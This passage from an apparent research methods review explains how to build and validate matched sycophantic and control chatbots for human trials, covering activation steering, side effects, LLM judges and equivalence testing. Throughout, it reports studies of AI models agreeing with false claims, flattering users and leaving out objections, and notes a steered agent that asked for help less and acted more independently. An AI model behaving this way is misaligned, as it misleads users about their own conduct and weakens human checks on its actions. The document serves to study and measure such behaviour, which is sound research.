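| Agreement with false claims | 16.6, 1.0 | 10.4, 1.5 | 7.1, 0.6 |
| Agreement with true claims | 8.7, 0.4 | 4.1, 0.2 | 7.6, 2.2 |
| Praise | 9.3, 0.4 | 3.9, 0.0 | 38.8, 7.9 |

The separation between false and true agreement is especially useful for a control because many anti-sycophancy prompts and training sets also make a model less likely to agree when users are right. A vector that targets only unwarranted agreement might avoid this.

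How cleanly steering works depends on the layer, though. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for false and true agreement are almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Steering in those early layers would therefore suppress both kinds of agreement. By layer 25 the similarity is about 0.07. Depending on the model and the vector, only 11% to 63% of layers gave an effect of at least 3 points that was also three times as large as the side effect.

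Researchers can also remove an unwanted direction from a vector before using it. If u is a direction of length 1 for praise, then

v′ = v − (v · u)u

is the part of the agreement vector at right angles to praise. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* reports that vectors cleaned in a similar way still changed the intended behaviour selectively.

These results are limited as evidence for a trial about quarrels. The main experiments used sums and simple facts, and steered the models towards more false agreement because they started with almost none. The separation was weaker on questions that invite common misconceptions. In longer conversations, the false-agreement vector made the model give way 0.26 turns earlier and the true-agreement vector 0.02 turns earlier, but the two had similar effects on how often the model changed its position (0.14 and 0.10 more reversals). The experiments also tested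 each vector's effect on only two other behaviours, so a vector that leaves praise unchanged could still change warmth, caution or length.

### Side effects on other behaviour

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured many more behaviours in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They steered three open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters along about 50 directions each, at five strengths. An LLM judge scored every reply for 67 behaviours on a four-point scale. Steering along one direction significantly changed an average of 22 to 33 behaviours besides the target, depending on the model. The median size of these side effects was 0.20 to 0.25 points, and the largest exceeded one point.

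About 64% of the variation in these side effects followed one pattern, in which models either took more initiative, explained more and gave more examples, or did less of all three. An experimenter who steers a control model should therefore first check how much it elaborates. Equalising word counts would not remove most of the side effects, since length accounted for at most 19% of them.

Steering with a sycophancy vector can change a model's warmth even if the vector is at right angles to the warmth vector. Ong and colleagues found that the angles between vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. One reason is that side effects need not be mutual. Steering one model towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Removing a direction with the formula above is still worth trying, but researchers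 can only tell whether it worked by checking the model's replies.

Vectors built for different traits may have much the same effect. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) built vectors for autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, attitude to risk and deference. The model carried out 50 tasks under 36 conditions, with tools for running code, searching the web and asking the user for help. All five vectors mainly affected whether the model acted independently or deferred to the user. At a strength of 2, the autonomy vector cut requests for help from 1.04 to 0.12 per task and raised other tool calls from 0.30 to 2.10.

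The vectors for risk and tool use show why a vector's label is poor evidence of what the vector does. They were almost exactly at right angles, and the model's activations predicted the two traits equally well. Yet the tool-use vector changed how the model worked, while the risk vector only made it do less. Yap studied an AI agent carrying out tasks, which is quite different from a conversation about a sister. Still, the finding suggests a danger that a vector meant to make a control model less agreeable could make it more self-willed in general, so that it asks fewer questions and gives more orders.

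Steering a model for another trait can also change its sycophancy. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) steered three small models to change refusals, bias or invented facts, then tested them on other aspects of safety. Social behaviours, which included sycophancy and human-like self-description, were the most vulnerable to side effects. An experimenter who steers a model for warmth or confidence should therefore measure its sycophancy, even if the trial is about something else.

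*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) audited Chen and colleagues' persona vectors. Subtracting the sycophancy vector from the activations of three ordinary models brought sycophancy below 6% at the highest strength, with coherence above 89%. The audit's safety tests covered a different use, in which researchers add the vector while fine-tuning on sycophantic examples, so that training shifts the weights less towards sycophancy, and remove it afterwards. General knowledge scores barely changed. But in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, compliance with unsafe requests rose from 42% to 59% on one test, fell from 67% to 61% on another and did not change on a third. Each figure comes from a single run. The disagreement between tests suggests that one safety test is not enough to clear a model, particularly if participants may mention medicines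 or self-harm.

### Is any push enough?

A steering vector can reduce sycophancy without representing sycophancy specifically. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) compared a purpose-built sycophancy vector with ready-made vectors for three roles: Skeptic, Judge and Devil's Advocate. It measured sycophancy as the model's log-probability for the answer that matched the user's opinion minus its log-probability for the alternative. Averaged over the three roles, the ready-made vectors achieved 68% of the purpose-built vector's reduction in Gemma 2 27B and 98% in Qwen 3 32B.

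They also tried ten random vectors of the same size. These lowered the score by only 0.15 in Gemma. In Qwen they lowered it by 0.76 on average and the effect varied widely, so part of the apparent success there may come from disturbing the model in any direction. Ong and colleagues found almost no effect of a random direction in a small check on another model. Experimenters therefore need to test random vectors on the model they plan to use.

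Steering with role vectors also changes how the model speaks. When told that water is a chemical element, the unsteered Qwen explained that it is a compound. The version steered towards Skeptic gave the same correction but began by saying that it must "respectfully disagree". It got the facts right on all 16 test claims, so it did not disagree with everything. But as a comparison for a sycophantic model, it would be closer to a challenging control than to a neutral one.

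Steering too strongly ruins the text. One steered Qwen model kept repeating "the truth that is the truth". Chia and colleagues also found that steering a single trait at a strength of 2 could make replies incoherent. They reduced the damage by keeping only the part of each vector that lies within the range of activations the model normally produces, which they estimated from 500 prompts. This helps keep replies coherent, but the remaining part may still contain warmth or other traits.

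### Steering compared with prompting

Kirk and colleagues report that raising λ by one unit in Llama increased relationship-seeking by 2.39 points on the 10-point scale. Equivalent steps described in a prompt increased it by 0.78 points in GPT-4o and 1.83 in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The steered Llama scored about 0.2 points lower on coherence than the two prompted models. Steering produced a wider range of behaviour, but the models differed as well as the methods, so without results from a prompted Llama we can't tell how much of the difference came from the vector.

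Prompts do better when an experimenter needs something specific. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, gave three open models targets at three levels of detail, from a broad trait such as autonomy down to the use of a particular word. They combined scores for the target, for following the user's request and for fluency into one number from 0 to 4. For Gemma-2-9B, averaged over personality, sentiment and language, the results were:

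| Target | Prompt without examples | Best steering method |
|---|---|---|
| Broad trait | 2.96 | 2.94 |
| Exact wording | 3.12 | 1.72 |

It makes sense to use the vector only for the difference in agreement between the arms, since "agree less" is a broad target. More detailed instructions, such as "acknowledge his tiredness, mention his sister's cooking and leave the verdict open", fit better in a system prompt that both arms share. That prompt can keep length, format and warmth similar, although experimenters have to check that both steered models still follow it.

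In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) offer a reason why steering is often less precise than prompting. They found that a prompt for sycophancy changed a small Llama model's activations a lot at some tokens and hardly at all at others. An ordinary steering vector is applied with equal strength at every token, including those where agreement isn't at stake. They trained a small function to set the strength at each token based on the activation there. It outperformed other steering methods and compared favourably with prompting on two of three benchmarks. In a trial, though, the dose would then depend on what each participant and model wrote, so the same λ would no longer mean the same dose for everyone.

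A steering vector and a prompt that shift the target trait equally can still differ in their other effects. In Fan's experiment, Llama-3.1-8B answered questionnaires as 100 simulated people. In some conditions, they first wrote about a time they had felt grateful or lacked control. In others, the model received a steering vector instead. The gratitude vector matched the writing task on the manipulation check at a strength of about 2.7, but at 2.5 it already produced more elevation, a related feeling, than the writing task did. A vector towards feeling in control lowered the desire for predictability, which the writing tasks did not reliably affect.

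Fan also included a version with neither the writing task nor a vector. For the lack-of-control questionnaire, leaving out the task raised reported fatigue as much as writing about a lack of control did. Without that version, readers would have attributed the increase to the vector. A trial should run both arms through the same software, prompts and servers, so that only λ differs.

### Setting up a steered pair

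The natural design for a study of sycophancy is to add the vector in one arm and subtract it in the other. But subtracting too much may make the model disagree with users even when they are right.

The reversal measure D can help find the steering strength λ at which the user's stated view no longer affects the verdict. Suppose D is 0.30 without steering and −0.10 at λ = −1. If D changes linearly with λ, it reaches zero at λ = −0.75. A sycophantic arm steered equally strongly in the opposite direction, at λ = 0.75, would have a D of 0.60. The experimenter should test both strengths directly, because real dose curves are not straight.

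A third arm, steered with a random vector of the same size, can represent the deployed level of sycophancy if tests show that the random vector doesn't change sycophancy. Using several random vectors and dividing participants among them is better, because any single vector may have peculiar effects.

Steering requires access to a model's internals, which rules out most leading commercial assistants. The table compares steering with the two other methods.

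| | System prompt | Fine-tuning | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Any model with a programming interface | Open weights, or a vendor's service with fewer settings | Open weights on servers the experimenter controls |
| Control of the dose | Coarse, through changes of wording | Moderate, but each dose needs a training run | Fine, by changing λ within a limited range |
| Resistance to override | Weak, and instructions fade | Uncertain under kinds of pressure absent from the training data | Strong at λ = ±1.5 in the test by Kirk and colleagues, untested at lower strengths |
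| Likely off-target differences | Coldness, hedging, length, stubbornness | Lower accuracy, the training writer's style, changed advice on other subjects | More or less elaboration, changed warmth or refusals, incoherence at high strengths |
| Closeness to the deployed assistant | High, since it can use the same model | Lower with a small open model, higher through a vendor's service | Lower, since it needs an open model, though λ can match the deployed level of the trait |

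## How can the two models be compared before the trial?

Whichever method produced the pair, its side effects show up in the replies. Prewritten messages can expose a cold or long-winded control before hundreds of people have talked to it. The tests can run in this order:

1. Collect user messages like those participants will send, and set some aside.
2. Write down how to score the target trait, which other properties to score, and how large a difference in each is acceptable.
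3. Send every message to both models several times, and score the replies without knowing which model wrote them.
4. Repeat the scoring on whole conversations with simulated users.
5. Change the pair if necessary, and run the final comparison on the messages set aside.

The second step comes early because an experimenter who has seen the differences can easily find reasons to dismiss them. The last step needs fresh messages because if the two models were adjusted until they passed on one set of messages, they may fail on others.

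The messages should include users who are right, wrong and debatable. If every user is wrong, a control that contradicts everybody gets a perfect score. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* uses the term "incorrect disagreement" for contradicting a user who is right, as when a user says that 18 − 12 is 6 and the model answers 5. Each account of a quarrel needs two versions with the same events. For example, a man who cancelled dinner thinks he was right to do so in one version and wrong in the other.

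### Scoring endorsement and reversal

The simplest score is the share of replies that endorse what the user did. Cheng and colleagues calculate this share only among replies that explicitly endorse or reject the user's action. For their 3,027 general requests for advice, a median of 885 replies per model did so.

Calculating the endorsement rate only from replies that take a side can mislead when one of the models is a neutral control. Suppose that out of 100 replies, the sycophantic model endorses 70, faults 10 and takes no side in 20, while the control endorses 6, faults 2 and takes no side in 92. The endorsement rates are 70/80, or 88%, and 6/8, or 75%, which makes two very different models look alike. An experimenter should report endorsing, faulting and neutral replies as shares of all 100.

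The reversal measure D compares verdicts when the user's stated view changes. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, offer a graded version for factual claims. LLM judges read a message and estimate what its writer would pay for a bet that returns $1 if the claim is true. Call this number v for the user's message and c for the model's reply. For each claim, Botas and colleagues fit

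ln[c/(1 − c)] = α + β ln[v/(1 − v)],

then average β over the claims and multiply by 100. A model with a score of 0 expresses the same support whatever the user believes. With a score of 28, if the user's support rises from 50% to 90%, the model's typically rises from 50% to about 65%. Botas and colleagues drop messages that contain new evidence, since a model ought to respond to that.

The study tested 18 models on 349 claims. When users asked questions, current flagship models scored from about 0 (Claude Fable 5) to 28 (GLM-5.2). When users assigned a task that took the claim for granted, they scored from 17 to 70, with Fable 5 rising to 19. A control that passes when the man asks who was right may therefore fail when he asks for help writing an indignant text to his sister, so the test set needs both kinds of request.

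The scores also depend on which model writes the messages. On conversational messages, every model tested scored 8 to 22 points higher when GPT-5.4-mini had written them than when Gemini 3 Flash had. The tested models' ranking hardly changed, so the method is better for comparing two models on the same messages than for certifying one as free of sycophancy.

### Counting the arguments

Conlon and Schwardmann scored their chatbots mainly by the arguments the bots raised. They wrote a codebook of 201 considerations for their 30 decisions, each favouring one direction. For example, when participants choose how many dull counting jobs to take on, the high implied hourly wage favours more jobs and the boredom favours fewer. They used Claude Sonnet 4 to mark which considerations the chatbot mentioned in each of 10,019 conversations, and to add any that the codebook lacked.

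The table shows how often the chatbots raised a consideration, calculated from the regression coefficients. "Up" and "down" stand for the two directions of a decision, such as more jobs or fewer.

| Consideration | Participant | Baseline | More sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours up | Leans up | 41.0% | 47.7% |
| Favours up | Leans down | 26.9% | 15.3% |
| Favours down | Leans down | 39.1% | 41.9% |
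| Favours down | Leans up | 24.5% | 15.6% |

Conlon and Schwardmann report differences of 29 and 59 percentage points for the two chatbots. Each difference is the sum of two gaps, one per direction. For the baseline chatbot, the sum is (41.0 − 26.9) + (39.1 − 24.5) = 28.7. An individual consideration was therefore more likely to come up when it suited the participant, by about 14 points with the baseline chatbot and about 29 points with the more sycophantic one.

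The four rows also show that the extra instruction raised the frequency of supporting considerations by about 5 points and lowered that of opposing ones by about 10. The chatbot therefore became more sycophantic mostly by leaving out objections, which an overall rating of agreement would not have shown.

Claude also rated each conversation from 1 to 9 for agreement and for flattery. The more sycophantic prompt raised both ratings in all 30 tasks.

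Full transcripts partly reflect what participants type, because someone who keeps asking about risks will hear more about risks. Conlon and Schwardmann therefore also scored the first replies to 60 standard messages, one for each leaning in each task. These openings were realistic because they were the experiment's default messages, and only 14% of participants edited theirs. The chatbots differed by 43 points in first replies (66 against 23) but by only 30 in whole conversations, so testing first replies alone may overstate the difference that participants experience.

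Researchers can also use standard messages to compare an experiment's chatbots with other models. Conlon and Schwardmann sent their messages to 102 other models. Their baseline chatbot was more sycophantic than 73.5% of these models, and their more sycophantic version exceeded all of them.

This comparison has weaknesses. Every model received the experiment's own system prompt, so the results describe the models under that prompt and not the vendors' apps, although the researchers also included replies from ChatGPT itself. The researchers scored replies with no argument for either side, about 27% of the total, as evenly balanced. Claude Sonnet 4, the original judge, became unavailable during the project, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the models added after April 2026. Experimenters should save every reply so that a new judge can rescore the whole set.

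To check the scores, four research assistants answered the same questions about 160 conversations. They agreed with Claude 79.0% of the time on whether the chatbot had raised a given consideration, and with each other 72.9% of the time. They marked 31% of considerations as present, so two people guessing at that rate would agree 57% of the time.

The 1-to-9 ratings were less reliable. For flattery, Claude's ratings correlated with the assistants' at 0.45, while the assistants' correlated with one another's at 0.22. For agreement, the correlations were 0.30 and 0.42. Claude also rated the baseline's agreement higher on average than the assistants did (7.5 against 5.8), and its ratings showed a smaller difference between the two chatbots (0.7 points against 1.2). Counting specific arguments looks like the better main measure, with the ratings as a supplement.

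### How far can an LLM judge be trusted?

Researchers often report a judge's agreement with people as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), the GPT-4o judge matched the majority of three annotators on 81.5% of 300 replies (κ = 0.63), while the annotators matched each other 75.2% of the time. The judge used by Huang and colleagues reached 86.4% agreement (κ = 0.73) after they excluded unclear cases. The judge in *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark of how models use remembered facts about users, reached 78% (κ = 0.54).

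Those figures are for yes-or-no verdicts. Judges do worse at rating degree. The *PersistBench* judge matched the human score exactly on 27 of 50 replies. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), judges' and people's ratings of deference in single replies correlated at only 0.14, though agreement improved when the researchers averaged each model's scores. That helps somewhat, because an experimenter needs only the two models' averages. But yes-or-no verdicts can miss differences in degree. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, found that a judge's verdict on whether a model had refused or complied accounted for only 29% of the variation in the same judge's sycophancy scores.

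Averaging removes random errors but not errors that consistently go in one direction. In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), two judges scored tutoring replies and disagreed on 530. The researchers read all 530 and labelled 520 sycophantic. The difficult replies mixed correction with reassurance, hedging and partial concession, as a polite control also tends to do. If a control endorses users in 30% of its replies but hedges so much that the judge misses a third of those endorsements, it will score 20% and look more neutral than it is.

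A judge's errors can also depend on which model's replies it grades. In *Sweet Talkers* (2026), which tested relationship advice, Gemini 3 Flash's scores were closer to human scores for GPT-5 Mini's replies than for its own. Experimenters should therefore compare the judge's scores with human scores separately for each arm.

The choice of human raters also matters. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with ratings from two human panels. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the ratings of three experts, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, so the crowdworkers were apparently responding to something different from what the judge and the experts responded to. If the trial's participants will be members of the public, some of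 the raters should be too.

Telling warranted agreement from unwarranted agreement is harder still. Pulipaka and colleagues tested whether three earlier sycophancy measures could do it. One measure counts any change from a right answer to a wrong one, or from wrong to right, after a challenge. When GPT-4o and Gemini 3.8 Flash graded the same answers to 400 questions, GPT-4o flagged 93 cases and Gemini flagged 40, but only 29 cases were flagged by both. Of the 40 cases Gemini flagged, Pulipaka and colleagues read 20 that their own judge had cleared. In nine, the model being tested had properly corrected a mistake. In the other 11, it had kept to a right answer, but Gemini had marked it wrong because of its wording or format.

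Another measure, ELEPHANT, has separate scorers for validating feelings, hedging and accepting the user's framing. Pulipaka and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, write 50 pairs of equally warm replies, in which one reply reached the warranted conclusion and the other sided with the user. The validation scorer flagged all 50 of the warranted replies and 48 of the others. The framing scorer did better on these pairs, flagging 10% of the warranted replies and 88% of the others, but in a second test it flagged 70% to 96% of correct replies, depending on their style. An experimenter who used such scores to choose a control would therefore select a cold model.

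Pulipaka and colleagues' judge told 48 of the 50 pairs apart, though they also designed the test, which may have favoured their judge. The test is still worth copying: before scoring anything else, an experimenter can write 50 such pairs about quarrels and check whether the judge tells them apart. The rubric should cover more than whether the model agreed. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* proposes three conditions: the user gave a cue, the model shifted towards it, and the reply became worse as a result.

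LLM judges also tend to favour long and fluent replies. To test for this, an experimenter can add two polite but empty sentences to a sample of replies and score them again. If the scores rise, the judge is unsuitable for comparing models whose replies differ in length. The experimenter can also limit the effect of either judge's biases by using two judges from different companies and having people read the cases on which they disagree. When Botas and colleagues replaced their two judges with a third, no significant ranking reversed, but scores on conversational messages changed by 2 to 3 points on average. Small differences between models are therefore less reliable than the ranking.

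### Off-target properties and longer conversations

The list of off-target properties depends on the trial. One for a trial about quarrels could look like this:

| Property | How to score it |
|---|---|
| Length and format | Count words, paragraphs and lists |
| Information | Count checkable claims, practical suggestions and mentions of the other person's view |
| Warmth of wording | People rate replies after someone has deleted the sentences about who was right |
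| Acknowledgment | Judge whether the reply takes up feelings the user mentioned |
| Confidence | Count hedges and compare them with what the user's account supports |
| Accuracy | Ask factual questions with no user opinion |
| Openness to evidence | Supply a decisive new fact and see whether the model revises its view |
| Safety | Mention medicines, violence or self-harm |
| Speed | Time the replies |

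Experimenters should delete the verdict from each reply before rating its warmth, because agreement can itself seem warm. They should also decide beforehand whether a difference in each property would be a confound or a consequence of sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann's more sycophantic chatbot stated fewer facts and gave the right answer less often than the baseline. Those differences would be confounds in a trial of validation alone, but part of the treatment in a trial of sycophancy as people encounter it.

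Removing shared lines of the prompt one at a time is also worthwhile. Conlon and Schwardmann had told both chatbots to be concise. Without that instruction, the baseline's first replies grew from 40 words to 84, but the share of supporting arguments hardly changed (64.3% with it, 62.3% without), so the instruction had not noticeably affected the trait they were studying.

The two models need to be compared over whole conversations as well as single replies, because models agree more with users who persist. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), the share of verdicts matching the user's position rose from 22% to 71% over conversations in which the user asked for the model's opinion directly.

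Another language model can play the user. Pulipaka and colleagues give their simulated user a profile with the facts of the case, a writing style, and a plan of what the user wants at each turn. The simulated user adapts to the replies but may not invent facts, and the model being tested sees only the user's messages. If the trial has eight rounds, the simulated conversations should also last eight rounds. Both models should be tested with the same profiles, and each turn should be scored separately.

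Simulated conversations vary from run to run. Repeating Pulipaka and colleagues' tests unchanged shifted sycophancy rates by 3 to 5 points and rates of acknowledgment failure by 4 to 11. Running the control model twice and comparing the results shows how much of a difference between the two models could be noise. Stronger simulators also exposed more acknowledgment failures, so finding none with a weak simulator is little evidence that a model has none.

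Once the two models' first replies differ, the simulated users send them different messages. An experimenter can also send both models the same fixed series of user messages. Some of these messages will fit the conversation awkwardly, but any difference in the replies must then come from the models.

### Showing that two models are close enough

After scoring, the experimenter wants to show that the models differ in sycophancy and hardly at all in anything else. An ordinary significance test can support the first claim but not the second, because a small test can miss even a large difference. An equivalence test can support the second, because it assumes the models differ by at least a set margin unless the data rule that out. The experimenter chooses the margin m and tests two hypotheses, that the true difference is m or more and that it is −m or less. Rejecting both at the 5% level shows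 equivalence, as does a 90% confidence interval for the difference that lies entirely between −m and m.

Suppose two models answer 82% and 80% of factual questions correctly, and the margin is 5 percentage points. With 500 questions each, treated as independent samples, the standard error is

√(0.82 × 0.18/500 + 0.80 × 0.20/500) = 0.025.

The 90% interval is 2 ± 1.645 × 2.5, or about −2 to 6 points. The difference is not significant, but the interval extends beyond 5, so the test has not shown equivalence. With 2,000 questions each, the interval is about 0 to 4 and the test shows equivalence.

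Giving both models the same questions allows a paired test, which needs far fewer. What matters then is how often the models disagree. Suppose that on the same 500 questions, only the first model is right on 30 and only the second on 20. The difference is still 2 points, but if p is the share of questions on which exactly one is right (0.10) and d is the difference (0.02), the standard error is

√[(p − d²)/n] = √[(0.10 − 0.0004)/500] = 0.014.

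The interval is now −0.3 to 4.3, so 500 questions are enough. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) calculated that paired tests typically needed about a quarter as many questions as unpaired tests, across 1,707 comparisons between language models and compressed copies of them.

To plan a paired test with 80% power when the true difference is zero, the number of questions is roughly

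n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × p/m².

With p at 0.10 and m at 0.05, that is about 340. Singh's version uses 0.84 instead of 1.28, which gives only about 60% power here because both null hypotheses have to be rejected at once. The required number rises steeply if the true difference is close to the margin. Power matters more when the list of properties is long. If six unrelated properties each have an 80% chance of passing, all six will pass only 26% of the time. Several replies to one message, or several turns of one conversation, don't count as separate questions, so the analysis should treat the message or conversation as the unit.

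Two models can have the same average accuracy and still differ in ways that matter. In 145 of Singh's comparisons the two models had identical accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. An experimenter should read the cases where the models' answers differ, in case the control is, for example, better on trivia and worse on medicine.

A difference can also be statistically significant and still too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark, reports this for four models whose English and Korean scores differed by up to 4.8 points, within a margin of 10. The same may be true of Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbots, which averaged 168 and 161 words per conversation. With about 5,000 conversations each, the 90% interval for the difference is roughly 5 to 10 words, which excludes zero but is well within a margin of 10%, or 17 words.

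### Setting the margins

Researchers have justified their margins in several ways. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses a margin of 3 points on a 100-point quality scale, because this is about 0.2 standard deviations and smaller than the usual disagreement between annotators. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses 5 percentage points, because the differences of interest were 30 to 48 points. Both rules are easy to apply, but neither accounts for how the difference would affect participants. Tying a margin to annotators' disagreement also has the odd effect of allowing larger differences when annotators agree less.

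For a trial, it makes more sense to work backwards from the outcome. If one unit of an off-target property changes the outcome by b, and the experimenter can tolerate a bias of t, the margin is

m = t/b.

In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, each additional checkable claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion, which gives a rough value of b for such claims. An experimenter who expects sycophancy to have a 3-point effect and will tolerate an error of a tenth of that, 0.3 points, can let the two models differ by up to one checkable claim per conversation.

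Biases from several properties can add up. If six properties each add the full 0.3 points allowed, all in the same direction, the total is 1.8 points, more than half the expected effect. The experimenter should therefore set a limit on the total bias and divide it among the properties, giving the widest margins to those that are hardest to match.

When nobody knows b, the experimenter can report the smallest margin that the data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does for a different kind of test. In the paired example that margin is 4.3 points, so readers can treat the models as equivalent only if they would accept a difference that large.

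### When a difference remains

Suppose the control makes four more claims per conversation than the sycophantic model, with a 90% interval of 3 to 5, and the margin is one claim.

**Rebuilding the pair** is the best choice if there is time. The experimenter could use the instructions that both models share to set the number of claims, then score every property again, because correcting one often changes another. Any final test needs messages that were not used in the correction.

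If every correction to the control creates a new problem, such as a curt tone when it gives fewer facts, the experimenter can add a second control to estimate the effect of the extra claims. Suppose the first control makes four more claims than the sycophantic model, and the second makes four more than the first. If average certainty is 54 with the sycophantic model, 49 with the first control and 48 with the second, four extra claims lower certainty by about 1 point. A control with as few claims as the sycophantic model would then average about 50, and the effect of sycophancy would be 4 points instead of 5. This assumes that the first four extra claims matter as much as the next four. If the three groups are of equal size, the adjustment also makes the standard error about 1.7 times as large.

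**The experimenter can state the difference and bound its effect.** If each extra claim shifts certainty by b = 0.30 points, a difference of up to five claims could bias the result by as much as 1.5 points. If the measured effect were 5 points, the true effect would then be between 3.5 and 6.5. If the extra claims could only have lowered certainty, the range narrows to 3.5–5. The experimenter should choose a generous value of b and publish the calculation before the trial.

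Bounding works for small differences in style or content. If either model gives dangerous advice about medicines or self-harm, the experimenter has to correct that model before anyone talks to it.

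## What should be checked once participants are talking to the models?

Tests before the trial use prewritten messages and simulated users. Participants write their own messages, react to what they read, and may not notice the trait that the experimenter built into the model. An experimenter therefore needs three measurements during the trial:

- Scored transcripts show what the models delivered, such as how often each one took the participant's side.
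- Ratings of the target trait show what participants perceived, such as whether they thought the chatbot took their side.
- Ratings of other qualities show what else they perceived, such as how warm, competent or biased the chatbot seemed, and how much effort the conversation took.

The three can differ. For example, the man who cancelled dinner might describe a model as balanced even though it sided with him in every reply.

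### What the models delivered

The LLM judge that scored the models before the trial can also score each reply in the real conversations, with the arm hidden. Cheng and colleagues did this for their live chats. The approving model endorsed users' actions at high rates throughout, and the condemning model did not. Reading the chats turn by turn also shows how many replies can differ between arms. Both models opened with the same fixed question, "What can I help you with?", and their eighth message usually wrapped up and thanked the user, which left about six turns in which they could differ.

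Cheng and colleagues replayed these conversations and found that the approving model resembled commercial ones. At each turn, they gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 the conversation so far and scored each model's next reply. A weakness of this comparison is that the histories already contained replies from the experiment's own models, and a model that reads several approving replies may simply write another.

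Replay is also the best way to handle conversations that diverge. If the control mentions that the sister had already cooked, the man may start defending himself, while in the other arm he may relax and talk about his week. By the sixth turn, the two models are responding to different conversations. With replay, an experimenter can take the histories from both arms and have both models write the next reply to each.

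| Endorsing replies at turn 6 (invented) | History from the sycophantic arm | History from the control arm |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic model replies | 85% | 75% |
| Control model replies | 35% | 25% |

In the trial, participants would see 85% in one arm and 25% in the other, a difference of 60 percentage points. But given the same conversation history, the models differ by 50 points. The other 10 points arise because the earlier conversations went differently in the two arms. The treatment caused those 10 points too, so they belong in its total effect.

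Comparing participants by what their transcripts contain is risky because someone who pleads for support may get more of it from either model.

Some participants will ask the model to change its manner, with messages such as "stop sitting on the fence". Kirk and colleagues tested such requests with simulated users before their trials, but real people may be more persistent or inventive. Both system prompts can include the same line on how to respond to these requests. The judge can flag each attempt and score the next reply, and the paper should report how often the model in each arm complied. Participants who succeed in changing the model should stay in the analysis, because they are probably the ones who most wanted agreement.

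Researchers can rarely publish transcripts from trials about private quarrels. Cheng and colleagues left theirs out of the public data to protect privacy and invite other researchers to request access. Publishing each reply's scores without its text would let others check at least part of the analysis.

### From being assigned a model to being affirmed by it

No model delivers its trait perfectly. Suppose that 75% of replies in the sycophantic arm affirm the participant and 25% do in the control arm, and that certainty is 0.10 standard deviations (SD) higher in the sycophantic arm. The 0.10 is the effect of being assigned to one model instead of the other. It comes from a difference of only 50 percentage points in affirmation, so moving from no affirming replies to nothing but affirming replies would have an effect of

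0.10 / (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.20 SD.

This is an instrumental-variable estimate, with random assignment as the instrument. Assignment shifts the share of affirming replies and doesn't depend on anything about the participant. The estimate avoids the problem with comparing transcripts because it uses only the difference between whole arms.

The estimate is right only if assignment affects certainty through affirmation alone. Suppose the control is also colder, and coldness accounts for 0.04 of the 0.10. Affirmation then accounts for 0.06, and its full effect is 0.06 / 0.50 = 0.12 SD rather than the estimated 0.20. Dividing by 0.50 has doubled the error from 0.04 to 0.08. The same division magnifies the error from any other off-target difference that remains after the earlier tests, and magnifies it more when the two models deliver similar amounts of affirmation.

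The calculation also assumes that each additional affirming reply matters as much as the last, which may be wrong if people stop noticing after the third. It also depends on how accurately the judge classifies replies. If the true shares are 85% and 15% and the judge misreads some replies in both arms, the divisor should be 0.70 and the scaled effect 0.14 SD. Dividing increases the standard error in proportion to the estimate, so a result that was too uncertain to interpret will remain so. The assignment effect should therefore be the main result, with the scaled figure beside it.

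### What participants noticed

A treatment may still have worked if it fails a perception check, meaning that people in both arms rate the target trait about equally. Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4o search participants' written reflections for descriptions of the AI as objective, unbiased or neutral. It found such descriptions in 7% of reflections on the sycophantic model and 8% of those on the non-sycophantic model (p = 0.18). Yet the two models gave opposite verdicts, and people's views of their own conduct shifted toward the verdict they received.

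The similar rates are not enough evidence to conclude that users could not tell when an AI was being overly agreeable, although *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, Stanford's article on the research, interprets them that way. More than 90% of the reflections did not mention objectivity, and Cheng and colleagues call the analysis limited and exploratory. A user can also notice that a chatbot agreed with him and still consider it objective because he thinks he was right. Dan Jurafsky, the senior researcher, says in the same article that users know models flatter them but don't realize how this affects them.

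Agreement can pass for neutrality, and its wording may help explain why. Stanford describes a user who had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. The model, which seldom used the word "right" in such cases, told him that his actions seemed to come from "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics" of the relationship.

Questions about the chatbot's behaviour are more useful than questions about its character. Researchers can check answers to "How often did the chatbot say or imply that you were right?" against the transcript, whereas answers to "Was the chatbot biased?" depend on whether the participant agreed with it. Agreement and challenge also need separate questions. Ibrahim and colleagues asked about both in their three-week study but summarised the answers as a single difference.

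A perception check can also succeed when the manipulation has little effect on outcomes. Kirk and colleagues gave half of their participants a model with memory by adding summaries of past conversations to its system prompt. Each week they asked everyone, "Did the AI seem to remember your previous conversations?" On a scale from 0 to 100, participants whose model had memory averaged 83.6 and the others averaged 33.0. Participants had noticed the difference, but memory had little or no effect on most outcomes.

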